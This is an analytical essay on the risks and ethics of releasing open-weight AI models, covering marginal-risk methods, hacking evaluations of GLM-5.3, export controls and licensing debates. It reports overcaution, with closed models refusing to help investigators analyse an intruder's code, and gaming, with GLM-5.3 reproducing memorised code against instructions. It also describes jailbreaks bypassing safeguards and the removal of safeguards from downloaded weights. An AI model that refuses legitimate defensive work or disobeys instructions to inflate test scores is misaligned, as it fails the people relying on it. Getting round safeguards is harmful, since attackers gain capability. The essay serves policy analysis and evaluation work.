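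1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the possible attackers, their resources and their methods. Here the attackers could be individual hackers, small groups or states.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already had an advantage, because they need only one working flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them. They also had automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes.
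3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders could run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders to report flaws, and build systems in layers so that one flaw does not expose everything.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to automate this work. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, but looking for flaws is also a legitimate job, so it is hard to tell an attacker's request from a defender's.
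5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Defenders could add language models to their own tools, and researchers had already used them to improve a popular fuzzer. Defenders also have better access to the systems they are protecting.
6. **State the assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

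They concluded that the marginal risk was low, but when they applied the same method to fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk. Users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, many of these models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone, and no good technical defence existed.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Those six might still have been right about the danger, but they did not show that open models had increased it. Asking for that evidence is useful, but it puts the burden of proof on people who worry about a release, and when a technology is new, evidence may be missing only because nobody has looked for it. The researchers, several of whom worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, acknowledged that their method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot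 cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

The risk a release appears to add also depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose each new open model makes attackers 10 per cent more effective than the one before. Every developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, but after eight releases attackers are more than twice as effective (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). Tse and colleagues take this point from the International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report accepts that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, and it leaves open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

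### Testing the most dangerous version

Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so testing only the version its developer ships can underestimate the risk. In August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, OpenAI tested what a well-funded attacker could do with the larger model. Its researchers trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on relevant tasks with access to a web browser, and for hacking, they trained it as an agent on the kind of puzzles used in security competitions.

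The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but not substantially more. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

This was a demanding test, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods or computing power. But OpenAI chose the danger level, ran the test and wanted to release the model. The comparison with o3 also leaves out that OpenAI could refuse requests to o3 and close an abuser's account, but could do neither for gpt-oss. A weaker model can still add risk if it reaches people whom the stronger model's developer would have turned away.

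Tse and colleagues consider this kind of test necessary before any frontier open-weight release. They explain that ordinary tests, which only send a model questions and read its answers, give a lower bound on its worst-case behavior, while altering the model gives a better estimate of the upper bound.

### Two failures of closed access

Two events in the summer of 2026 gave defenders practical reasons to want models of their own. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful public model. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reports that three days later the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not practically check nationality across a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, although the government had not ordered a complete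 shutdown.

The order was the first export control on particular AI models, as opposed to chips. Anthropic called it disproportionate and said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the capability that worried the government. About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter saying the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Access returned within weeks.

The Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the order as evidence that American models were unreliable. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, notes that the model went first to subscribers of Z.ai's coding service. Those subscribers were using a hosted product, which Z.ai or a government could also have withdrawn. Users gained protection against withdrawal when they could download the weights, which was possible by late June.

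Switching also meant using a weaker model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but significantly behind the strongest closed American models. It was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. A security team that moved from Fable 5 to GLM-5.2 could keep working, but with a tool about as good as one it might have used four months earlier. For many teams, that would be much better than having no model.

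In July an intruder broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. The Next Web reports that American closed models refused to analyse the attacker's code, so the investigation used GLM-5.2, which reviewed more than 17,000 actions. Kapoor and colleagues described this difficulty in 2024. An investigator who asks how malicious code works may send almost the same request as a criminal who wants to use it, so a safeguard that blocks the criminal can also block the investigator.

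The intrusion is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that will not refuse, though that model does not have to be open. OpenAI and Anthropic let registered organisations use their most capable security models, which would presumably have answered an approved team's questions. But a company in the middle of an attack may not have time to apply, and a small one may not qualify. Neither would need approval to use an open model it had already downloaded.

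Attackers benefit from the same property. An open model made the intrusion easier to investigate, but this one case doesn't show how many attacks open models have made easier.

### The July letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined that weekend. Some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and the signatories wanted to discourage restrictions.

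The signatories' case is almost entirely practical. They argue that with open weights, start-ups, universities and public institutions could build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for simple tasks. Developers, cloud services and chip makers would have to compete, and customers could keep control of their data and avoid lock-in. The signatories asked the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared data and tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

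They also concede that open weights have "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of a model after release and modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They expect a large community of researchers to find and correct an open model's faults, as they say happened with open source software.

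These are separate arguments. Defenders who use an open model to find flaws in their own software need only a capable model, which a closed developer could also sell them, but researchers who want to find and correct faults in the model itself often need its weights. The analogy with software is weaker than the signatories suggest, because the evidence that open code is safer is mixed, and outsiders cannot read a model's weights the way they read source code or send every user a correction.

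Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a statement on the company's website. In it, Anthropic denies ever advocating a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He also agrees that there should be targeted legal measures against improper distillation.

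Amodei argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He proposes stricter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover hacking, biology and whether the model behaves as its developers intend. He says China would have to take part for the tests to be effective.

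The main disagreement is about defence. Amodei reads *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* as claiming that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He rejects both claims and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. But the paper is more cautious than he suggests. It says that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety and that open models broaden defensive capability, but not that defenders always gain more. Both sides could accept that open weights help defenders and still disagree about whether they help attackers more.

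Amodei wants testing to settle such questions. Testing a model before release can show whether it can break into a system or help repair one, but not whether a hospital will install the repair, which depends on the hospital's staff and budget.

### Who gains from each position

Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to produce more of these models. Hugging Face distributes them, Reflection builds them, Dell sells servers that can run them, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backs many start-ups that need cheap AI. CrowdStrike sells protection against cyberattacks.

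Anthropic sells access to closed models, so free alternatives can take its customers. The Next Web adds that the White House has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3, which gives Anthropic a direct commercial grievance. The investor Bill Gurley attributed Anthropic's refusal to sign to business strategy. But OpenAI and Google also sell closed models, and they signed. Amodei also opposed a ban that would have protected Anthropic from Chinese competitors.

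His other proposals could still help Anthropic. Chip controls and action on distillation would slow some of its rivals. A compulsory test might also be harder for an open model to pass, since its developer can't rely on monitoring users or closing accounts. That extra difficulty may fairly reflect a real difference in risk, but it would benefit companies that sell closed models.

In June, Anthropic argued that restricting one model does not remove the capability. Open-weight supporters were saying the same in July, and The Next Web accuses Anthropic of inconsistency. Anthropic's positions are compatible, because it wanted to keep selling a model it could monitor and withdraw, not to publish the weights. However, its June argument does count against claims that withholding any single model will keep a capability from attackers for long.

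### Patches and vaccines

Amodei gives biology as an example of a field where attackers may have the advantage. He worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against that weapon would take years even in the best case. He points to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid vaccines.

In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid virus, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. American regulators did not authorise any Covid vaccine until December. An AI model that designed a vaccine instantly would have saved only days, because most of the time before authorisation went on trials and manufacturing, and delivering doses to most of the population took many more months.

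AI can speed up much more of the defence in software than in biology. It can find a flaw, then write and test a patch, which the developer can send to millions of computers in a day. If attackers and defenders find a flaw at the same time, a company that takes a week to repair it is exposed for that week, while a population waiting for a new vaccine could be exposed for a year or more.

The contrast is less sharp in practice. Vulnerable copies of software can stay in use long after a fix is ready, as happened with Log4j. A medical device that nobody can update may be exposed for as long as it is in use. Biological attackers also face difficulties that hackers do not, because they need materials, equipment and laboratory skills. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed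 for a biological attack. They added that information might not be the main obstacle. The models in those studies were much weaker than current ones, so the results are weak evidence about models in 2026, but the physical obstacles remain. Some biological defences also don't depend on a new vaccine. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for something dangerous.

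Developers may also find it easier to keep dangerous biology out of a model than to keep out hacking. Tse and colleagues report that removing hazardous material from the training data is among the most durable protections. Models trained this way resist later attempts to restore the knowledge much better than models that developers correct after training, and they do no worse on unrelated tasks. However, a user can still supply the missing information while using the model.

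Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary programming, because finding a flaw in a program requires understanding code. In its description of *GLM-5.3*, the successor to GLM-5.2, Z.ai reports that the model's hacking ability developed faster than expected as the company extended the later stages of training. Z.ai calls this ability "emergent", but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company also specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments.

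A developer could therefore reasonably publish a model that is good at programming but knows little dangerous biology. Someone can accept that open weights help defenders in software without accepting the same claim about biology.

### What GLM-5.3 changed

The low marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 depended on what open models could do then, and they have since improved. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models at hacking. In July 2026 it estimated that GLM-5.2 was only 4 to 7 months behind. Kimi K3 soon overtook GLM-5.2. In CAISI's testing, it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into a working attack.

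Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for about two weeks while selected security companies tested it. Gabriel Wagner of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

On 29 September Anthropic published a critical report on the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had shared only with selected defenders since April. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, sets out the main results:

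| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks on known flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Taking full control of open source programs, over 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

The two models' success rates on the Chrome test were 12.2 and 13.7 per cent, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size if the attempts were independent. The second test produced too few successes to rank the two models, but GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero on it, which suggests that GLM-5.3 could do something its predecessor could not.

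One of Anthropic's researchers also set GLM-5.3 to work for a day on a copy of a popular browser and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. This was only one trial, and an expert ran it.

Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, but acknowledged that defenders can benefit too. The figures measure how well the safeguards work as Z.ai published them. Better safeguards would have stopped more casual misuse, but determined users could still have removed them from a downloaded copy.

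Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its report needs some outside confirmation, which two other groups have provided. CAISI had already assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and rated it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The security company Irregular then tested it on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. To complete those three, the model had to move between machines in a simulated network, recover from failed approaches and extract the target data.

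Some hacking tests may exaggerate a model's ability to find flaws in code it has never seen. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had added to open source programs, the model often remembered the original code and could compare the two versions. Remembered code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In separate tests, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so. Remembered code is less of a problem for the browser trial, where the flaws were unknown.

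GLM-5.3 is also a reason to doubt how developers assess earlier releases. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai says all the improvement came from further training, which more than doubled its scores on tests of exploiting flaws. A group with enough skill and money could probably have trained the GLM-5.2 weights in a similar way. The marginal risk of releasing GLM-5.2 in June therefore included some of the risk from what others could later train it to do. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, discussed with ChinaTalk how governments could further train open models such as GLM and Kimi into powerful cyber weapons.

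### No wave of attacks, so far

Nathan Lambert, who studies open models and writes *Interconnects*, gave the main reply to Anthropic. On 6 October, he argued that the case for banning open models was weaker because nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model more than a month after its weights came out (summarised in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

The lack of public reports tracing serious attacks to GLM-5.3 is relevant evidence, but not very strong. The developer of an open model can't see how people use it, and victims may never learn which model an attacker used. Suppose there is an even chance that criminals are using GLM-5.3 for serious attacks, and that if they are, there is a 20 per cent chance that someone publicly traces an attack to the model within a month. After a month with no such report, the chance that they are using it falls only from 50 to about 44 per cent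 (0.4 ÷ 0.9). The evidence would be stronger if the period without reports were longer, or if attacks were easier to trace.

Attackers may also lack skill. In June a researcher told Axios that many AI-written attacks found in real use were not very good, because criminals had not yet learned to use the models on a large scale (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). That could explain why Anthropic's expert did so much with GLM-5.3 in a day while the public saw no wave of attacks. But this protection is temporary, since people learn and can sell easier-to-use tools to others.

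By the end of October Lambert was less certain. His *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes a rush of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities that people had started to call "Black October". He thought the strain on security teams looked like "the system working", because more people were trying to repair the internet. The rise in disclosures does not show that open weights caused more attacks, because defenders also use AI to find flaws and could be responsible for much of the rise. Saxe argues that AI has so far favoured defenders, partly because it lets them remove large numbers of bugs.

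The 2024 assumption that defenders would have better tools held for a while. Selected organisations had access to Mythos Preview almost five months before the GLM-5.3 weights were released, and Fasano and colleagues credit those organisations with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The assumption that defenders would invest enough has held up less well, given the growing backlog of unpatched flaws in open source projects. Nobody yet knows whether the balance between attack and defence has changed dramatically. The marginal risk of releasing a model like GLM-5.3 is clearly higher than it was for the models of 2024, but its size is uncertain.

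For software, the advantage probably depends on how fast each defender can fix flaws. A large company with paid developers can use an open model to find flaws in its software and fix them within days. A volunteer project can find the same kinds of flaws but lacks the staff to fix them all, and an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. Delaying the release of weights by two weeks therefore gives the large company useful time but does little for the volunteers.

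### A stricter threshold for open weights

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework for deciding when to release frontier open-weight models. Tse and colleagues, who wrote it, ask developers to consider four things together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will use the model, and who can supervise it there.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, from criminals to ordinary mistakes.
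- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do that would make the harm possible.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

They recommend stricter thresholds for open weights than for closed models, so a level of ability that is acceptable behind a company's controls can be too dangerous to publish. A developer can judge a closed model with its safeguards in place, but it should judge an open one by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it. Once the weights are available to everyone, a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered copy, which people with no technical skill can then download.

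The first three factors determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much risk a society can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no numerical scale, so the scores in this example are invented. Suppose a model creates a risk of 4 as a closed product and 6 as an open one, and a society can absorb 5. The developer could offer the closed version but should not publish the weights. If better patching and more checks on DNA orders later raise resilience to 7, the developer could publish the same weights.

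Open weights can raise resilience by giving defenders tools they can adapt and run without a supplier, as the investigation at Hugging Face showed. Tse and colleagues say this lowers overall risk only if defenders improve faster than open models gain new abilities and reach attackers. Their condition makes the disagreement between Amodei and the letter's signatories partly measurable, for example by comparing how fast organisations install patches with how fast models find new flaws.

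The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a green model with basic precautions. A yellow model needs a restricted or gradual release, such as access for approved researchers. A red model exceeds what the developer regards as acceptable, so the developer should suspend the release. If people discover only after release that a model is red, the developer can no longer withdraw it, so others have to respond.

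Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of a gradual release, since security partners tested it before Z.ai published the weights. Three of the eight contributors to their framework work for Z.ai. The framework treats durable safeguards as essential to the safety of open weights, but Anthropic's testers easily bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards, so the example looks weaker. The delay gave partners some time to prepare, but the weights were available to everyone once it ended.

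The framework also leaves developers a lot of discretion. They combine the four considerations in a "holistic judgment", so two companies could reach opposite decisions about the same model. A company that wants to publish can be optimistic about resilience, which is harder to test than a model's abilities. Tse and colleagues leave out the risk of people losing control of AI, because they see no substantial evidence that open weights increase it.

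Resilience also varies between countries. A rich country may have well-staffed hospitals and security teams that can install patches in days, while a poorer one may rely on old computers that nobody maintains. The developer can't publish weights for the rich country alone. If it bases its threshold for release on that country's resilience, people in the poorer one will face a risk that their defences can't handle.

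## Moral arguments about releasing powerful models (2017 to 2026)

When a developer publishes a powerful model, people in a country with weak defences bear part of the risk, although nobody asked them and they may gain little. Testing can help estimate that risk, but it can't settle whether the developer may impose it. That depends on what developers owe to users, other scientists, citizens and strangers.

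Advocates of openness have offered at least four principled arguments for publishing weights. Some may not require publication, because a developer can share a model in more limited ways. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) lists several, including gated access, where only approved people get the model, and hosted access, where outsiders use it on someone else's computers. An independent auditor could also examine a closed model and publish the findings. Such limits do not always last. Google once withheld the code for a technique that copies artistic styles, citing possible misuse, but within 11 days one person had reproduced the technique and published it.

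### Users' freedom over their own computing

Applied to AI, Stallman's argument for free software runs roughly as follows:

1. People should control the computing they rely on.
2. They control it only if they can run, study, change and share the program that does it.
3. A closed model leaves all of this to its developer.
4. Therefore anyone who offers a model to users owes them these freedoms, which requires publishing at least the weights.

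Stallman treats publishing source code as a duty. He objects to calling published code a "gift" to humanity, because a gift goes beyond what morality requires, which implies that keeping the code closed would have been legitimate. If publishing is a duty, a developer needs a strong reason to withhold the code, whereas almost any reason would be enough to withhold a gift.

Under this argument, a company that publishes a model's weights but keeps its training code and data secret has met only part of its duty. The Open Source Initiative says that weights alone let people exercise only some of the four freedoms, and those only to a degree.

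It demands less in another respect, because the duty is to a program's users, and free software licences let people write a program and keep it to themselves. A developer that thinks a model is too dangerous could keep it from everyone without wronging any user. By the same reasoning, selling access to the model through a closed interface, which is how most frontier developers make their money, would wrong the customers.

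Audits are a poor substitute for open weights because an auditor can tell users whether a model spies on them, but the users still can't change it. However, the first premise concerns people's own computing, so it doesn't justify using a model to break into a hospital's computers. A developer can't publish weights that work only for the uses the premise does justify.

### The scientific norm of sharing

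In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described sharing as one of the norms of science, which he called "communism". Under this norm, discoveries belong to the whole scientific community because scientists build on earlier work, and the discoverer can claim recognition but not ownership. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), notes that universities still have a relatively strong culture of openness and depend less than companies do on monopoly profits.

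One moral argument for releasing AI models is that people who draw on shared knowledge owe their own additions to it. AI companies have drawn on decades of published research, and their models add to that knowledge, so by this argument the companies should publish them.

The doubtful step is treating a model as a discovery. The discoveries are arguably how the developer trained it, what it can do and how it fails, and a company can publish all of these without the weights. The weights are more like the engineered mice that medical researchers share with other laboratories but not with the public. Researchers who study what happens inside a model do need the weights, or a way to run experiments on them, but giving access to approved researchers would be enough. Someone other than the developer should approve them, since a developer could leave out its critics.

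Scientists have also limited sharing when they thought it was dangerous. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for the work. In the early 2000s, some people thought two published studies could help make biological weapons, and a group of journals then agreed to screen papers for such information.

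Developers may also owe something to the writers and artists whose work they used for training, but that debt is easier to pay in money. Seger and colleagues discuss a "Windfall Clause", under which a company would promise to give away a meaningful portion of its profits if they exceeded, for example, 1 per cent of the world's economic output.

### Protection against concentrated power

Elizabeth Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, considers the prevention of concentrated power the clearest argument for open models, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). Its steps are:

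1. Whoever controls the most advanced AI will have great economic and political power.
2. No small group should have such power unless others can check it.
3. Publishing the weights gives others the same AI, and with it a way to check that group.
4. Therefore developers should publish the weights.

Elon Musk gave a similar reason when he helped found OpenAI in 2015. He thought that if everyone had AI, no small group could have a superpower.

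The third premise is the weakest. Bostrom points out that when everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more, and people who are already rich or powerful can buy more of it. Openness might then take power from one AI company and give it to existing governments and large corporations. Some people would prefer that, but it wouldn't give power to everyone.

Free weights can also create a new dependence. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares China's open models to Huawei's expansion in telecommunications. In Sharma's account, China gives the weights away and sells the technology around them, and the countries that adopt the models end up depending on it. They can keep their copies, but they may still rely on Chinese companies for cloud services, support and the next version.

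Governments can limit a closed developer's power without requiring it to publish its weights, through measures such as competition law, audits and public oversight. These measures work only if the government is trustworthy, and a government may be allied with the company or may want that power for itself. When the American government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, no audit could have kept them running. Weights that people have already downloaded give some protection when institutions fail.

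That protection often needs only a good model, even one several months behind the best. The argument therefore supports a steady supply of capable open models more than the immediate release of every frontier model. It would support faster release if a few months' lead let one group overpower everyone else, because an older model would then be little help.

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

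Companies often describe this spreading of power as "democratising" AI. Seger and colleagues found that people use the word for four different goals:

- **Use:** more people can use AI tools.
- **Development:** more people can help to design and build AI.
- **Profits:** more people share in the money that AI earns.
- **Governance:** more people influence decisions about how developers build, use and share AI.

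Publishing weights mainly helps people use and develop models. Seger and colleagues argue that governance should take priority, because wider access is good only if it serves the interests and values of the people it affects. Sometimes the public prefers less access, as with laws that restrict certain medicines. If voters decided that a model was too dangerous to publish, withholding it would be the democratic choice.

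*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) similarly concludes that publishing a model lets more researchers and developers influence how AI develops, but does little to increase the wider public's influence over decisions about AI.

Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-model company Stability AI, defended open models by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". But Stability AI was itself unelected, and although anyone could use the model it published, the public had no say in whether it was released.

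A model can benefit many people even if few have access to it. For example, a program that searches for new medicines is directly useful to fairly few researchers, but others could use it to find poisons. An approved laboratory could run it and make the medicines it finds available to everyone.

Seger and colleagues suggest several ways to involve the public, including ordinary legislation and citizens' assemblies chosen by lot. Assembly members can question experts before making recommendations. Meta has tried similar methods for difficult policy questions. An assembly could decide what level of risk is acceptable, and technical auditors could estimate whether a particular model exceeds it.

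Democratic decisions can still be unjust. A majority might ban a model that a minority needs for its safety, and one country's voters can't speak for people elsewhere who would face the risk or lose the benefit. People under a dictatorship have no democratic process to rely on.

### Access for people under authoritarian rule

Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, makes the case for these people in Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (November 2026). He imagines a dissident who has one night to plan a protest and needs an AI assistant to finish in time. His argument can be put in four steps:

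1. People have a right to speak, report and organise, even where their government forbids it.
2. Against a government that uses AI for surveillance and censorship, they need AI too.
3. A closed model endangers them, because its developer can read their requests and governments can ask the developer for information about users.
4. Therefore developers should publish models that people can run privately on their own machines.

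Gladstein adds that closed models usually require a credit card from a trustworthy bank, which excludes billions of people. He reports that activists have used AI agents to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for communicating when the internet goes down.

The right in this argument is a matter of principle, but whether people need the weights to exercise it depends on what closed services can offer. If a closed service were cheap, completely private and impossible for any government to block, the dissident wouldn't need the weights. No such service exists, and audits can't create one, because a court could still order a company to hand over user data after an auditor has confirmed that it protects its users.

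Open weights don't fully solve the problem either. Gladstein accepts that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the agents activists need, and the largest open models need expensive hardware. A human rights organisation could run one of the largest models on its own servers for activists abroad. The activists would have to trust that organisation, but it may be safer than a company that has to comply with their government's requests.

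The police can download the same model as dissidents. A large state such as China can build its own surveillance tools, so another open model may help its dissidents more than its police. A poorer dictatorship that could not build such tools might gain much more from the model.

Dissidents' future supply of open models is also uncertain. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Gladstein names China as a leading example of AI-powered repression. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping's July speech encouraged openness but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. If it restricts new releases, dissidents may not get better models.

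Of the four arguments, this one gives the clearest reason to publish weights instead of offering supervised access, because supervision puts the dissident in danger. But planning a protest or writing an app doesn't require a model that can break into computers or design a virus, so the argument supports publishing models useful for such work and adds little to the case for publishing the most dangerous ones.

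### What developers owe to strangers

The first opposing principle is that nobody may expose strangers to a serious risk for other people's benefit unless the strangers consent or there is a justification they could reasonably accept. Publishing a dangerous model exposes people who can't opt out to that risk, so the developer needs such a justification.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, write that without substantial progress on safeguards and standards, each new open-weight model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". They object that developers alone decide whether to release a model, whereas in a medical trial patients consent and an independent committee reviews the plan. Özcan and colleagues propose stricter conditions for more capable models, and suggest that in high-stakes fields some weights might eventually be available only to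 verified users.

Requiring consent from everyone would be too strict. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, and nobody could publish a chemistry textbook if every possible victim had a veto. A more reasonable test is whether the people at risk share in the benefits and whether the developer has taken the precautions they would want. The principle also applies to closed models, since customers can misuse them. Withholding a model can also harm strangers, for example if their hospital needed it to repair its software.

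A separate objection is that someone who knowingly helps a wrongdoer shares the blame, and a developer can foresee that some people who download its model will use it to harm others. Defenders of open models reply that the criminal makes the choice, just as a murderer does with a kitchen knife. This reduces the developer's responsibility but doesn't remove it. How much remains depends on how serious the harm is, how much the model contributed and how easily the developer could have prevented it. A shopkeeper can refuse to sell a knife to someone making threats, and a closed developer can cancel an account, but a developer that publishes weights gives up that ability before it knows who the users are.

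A third principle is to be cautious before irreversible acts, such as publishing weights. This is a good reason to wait when the developer expects to learn something useful in the meantime. It can't justify waiting forever, because delay can also do permanent harm. For example, a patient may die of a disease that researchers could have learned to treat if they'd had the model sooner.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

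In 2022 some developers tried to publish weights while forbidding harmful uses. BigScience, a project of more than 1,000 volunteers that Hugging Face coordinated and the French government helped fund, released a language model called BLOOM under a Responsible AI License (RAIL). Stability AI used a similar licence for its image model, Stable Diffusion. Both licences let people use, change and share the model, even commercially, but forbade uses such as breaking the law, exploiting children, spreading false information to harm others and giving medical advice. Anyone who passed on the model or an altered version had to pass on the same restrictions, much as copyleft licences require people to pass on the freedoms they received.

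A licence that forbids some uses unavoidably conflicts with free software, because it can't give users the freedom to run the program for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative's definition also rules out restrictions on fields of use. In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation published a letter, which wxie (2026) summarises in *RAIL*. In it, the foundation called any licence that denies users their freedom "by definition nonfree and unethical". RAIL is nonfree by definition, but the claim that it is also unethical needs a further argument.

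The foundation also makes a partly practical argument. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes its claim that such licences prevent people from using a program for the common good. GNU Project's *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* gives the example of an author who hates spinach and licenses a program for processing any vegetable except spinach. If many authors did this, users would have to check the licences of hundreds of components before each task, and most would probably switch to proprietary systems.

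The Free Software Foundation rejects even a ban on using software for torture, arguing that nobody could enforce it. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022) explains that if one author banned a use, others might forbid uses in war or meat production, until complying with every licence became practically impossible. It also quotes the Open Source Initiative: "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too."

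The worry about conflicting licences is convincing for an operating system with hundreds of parts, but it matters less for a single model with a short, standard list of forbidden uses. Enforcement is the greater difficulty with RAIL. The developer has to discover a violation before it can complain to the user, ask a website to remove the model or go to court. The licence could also stop beneficial uses more reliably than criminal ones, because a hospital's lawyers would probably respect the ban on medical advice, while a blackmailer would ignore the ban on harming others.

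The ethical source movement promotes similar restrictions for ordinary software to protect human rights. The Turing Way's *‘Ethical Source’* reports that few projects have adopted the movement's licences so far. A community can still use such licences to tell users what it considers wrong, which may influence people who want its respect.

### How open source developers see their responsibility

Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, studied developers who knew that people were misusing their work. They interviewed 11 people involved in an open source program for making deepfakes, videos that replace one person's likeness with another's. A 2019 study had found that 96 per cent of online deepfakes were pornography made without consent. The project publicly opposed such uses and banned people who asked for help with them.

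Several participants thought they could do little more. One leader said that people were free to use free software and "we can't do anything about that", although he had helped to choose the licence. The leaders had considered a filter to block pornography, but expected users to remove it or move to a copy of the project with no ethical rules. One participant thought a filter would still stop many people who wanted quick results and did not understand the code.

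Others said the program was only a tool, and that nobody blames a paint manufacturer for an offensive painting. Many thought deepfakes would spread whatever they did, because the original algorithm was already public and other programs could replace theirs. One leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports, but he tried not to read those details because he wanted to use the reports to improve the software.

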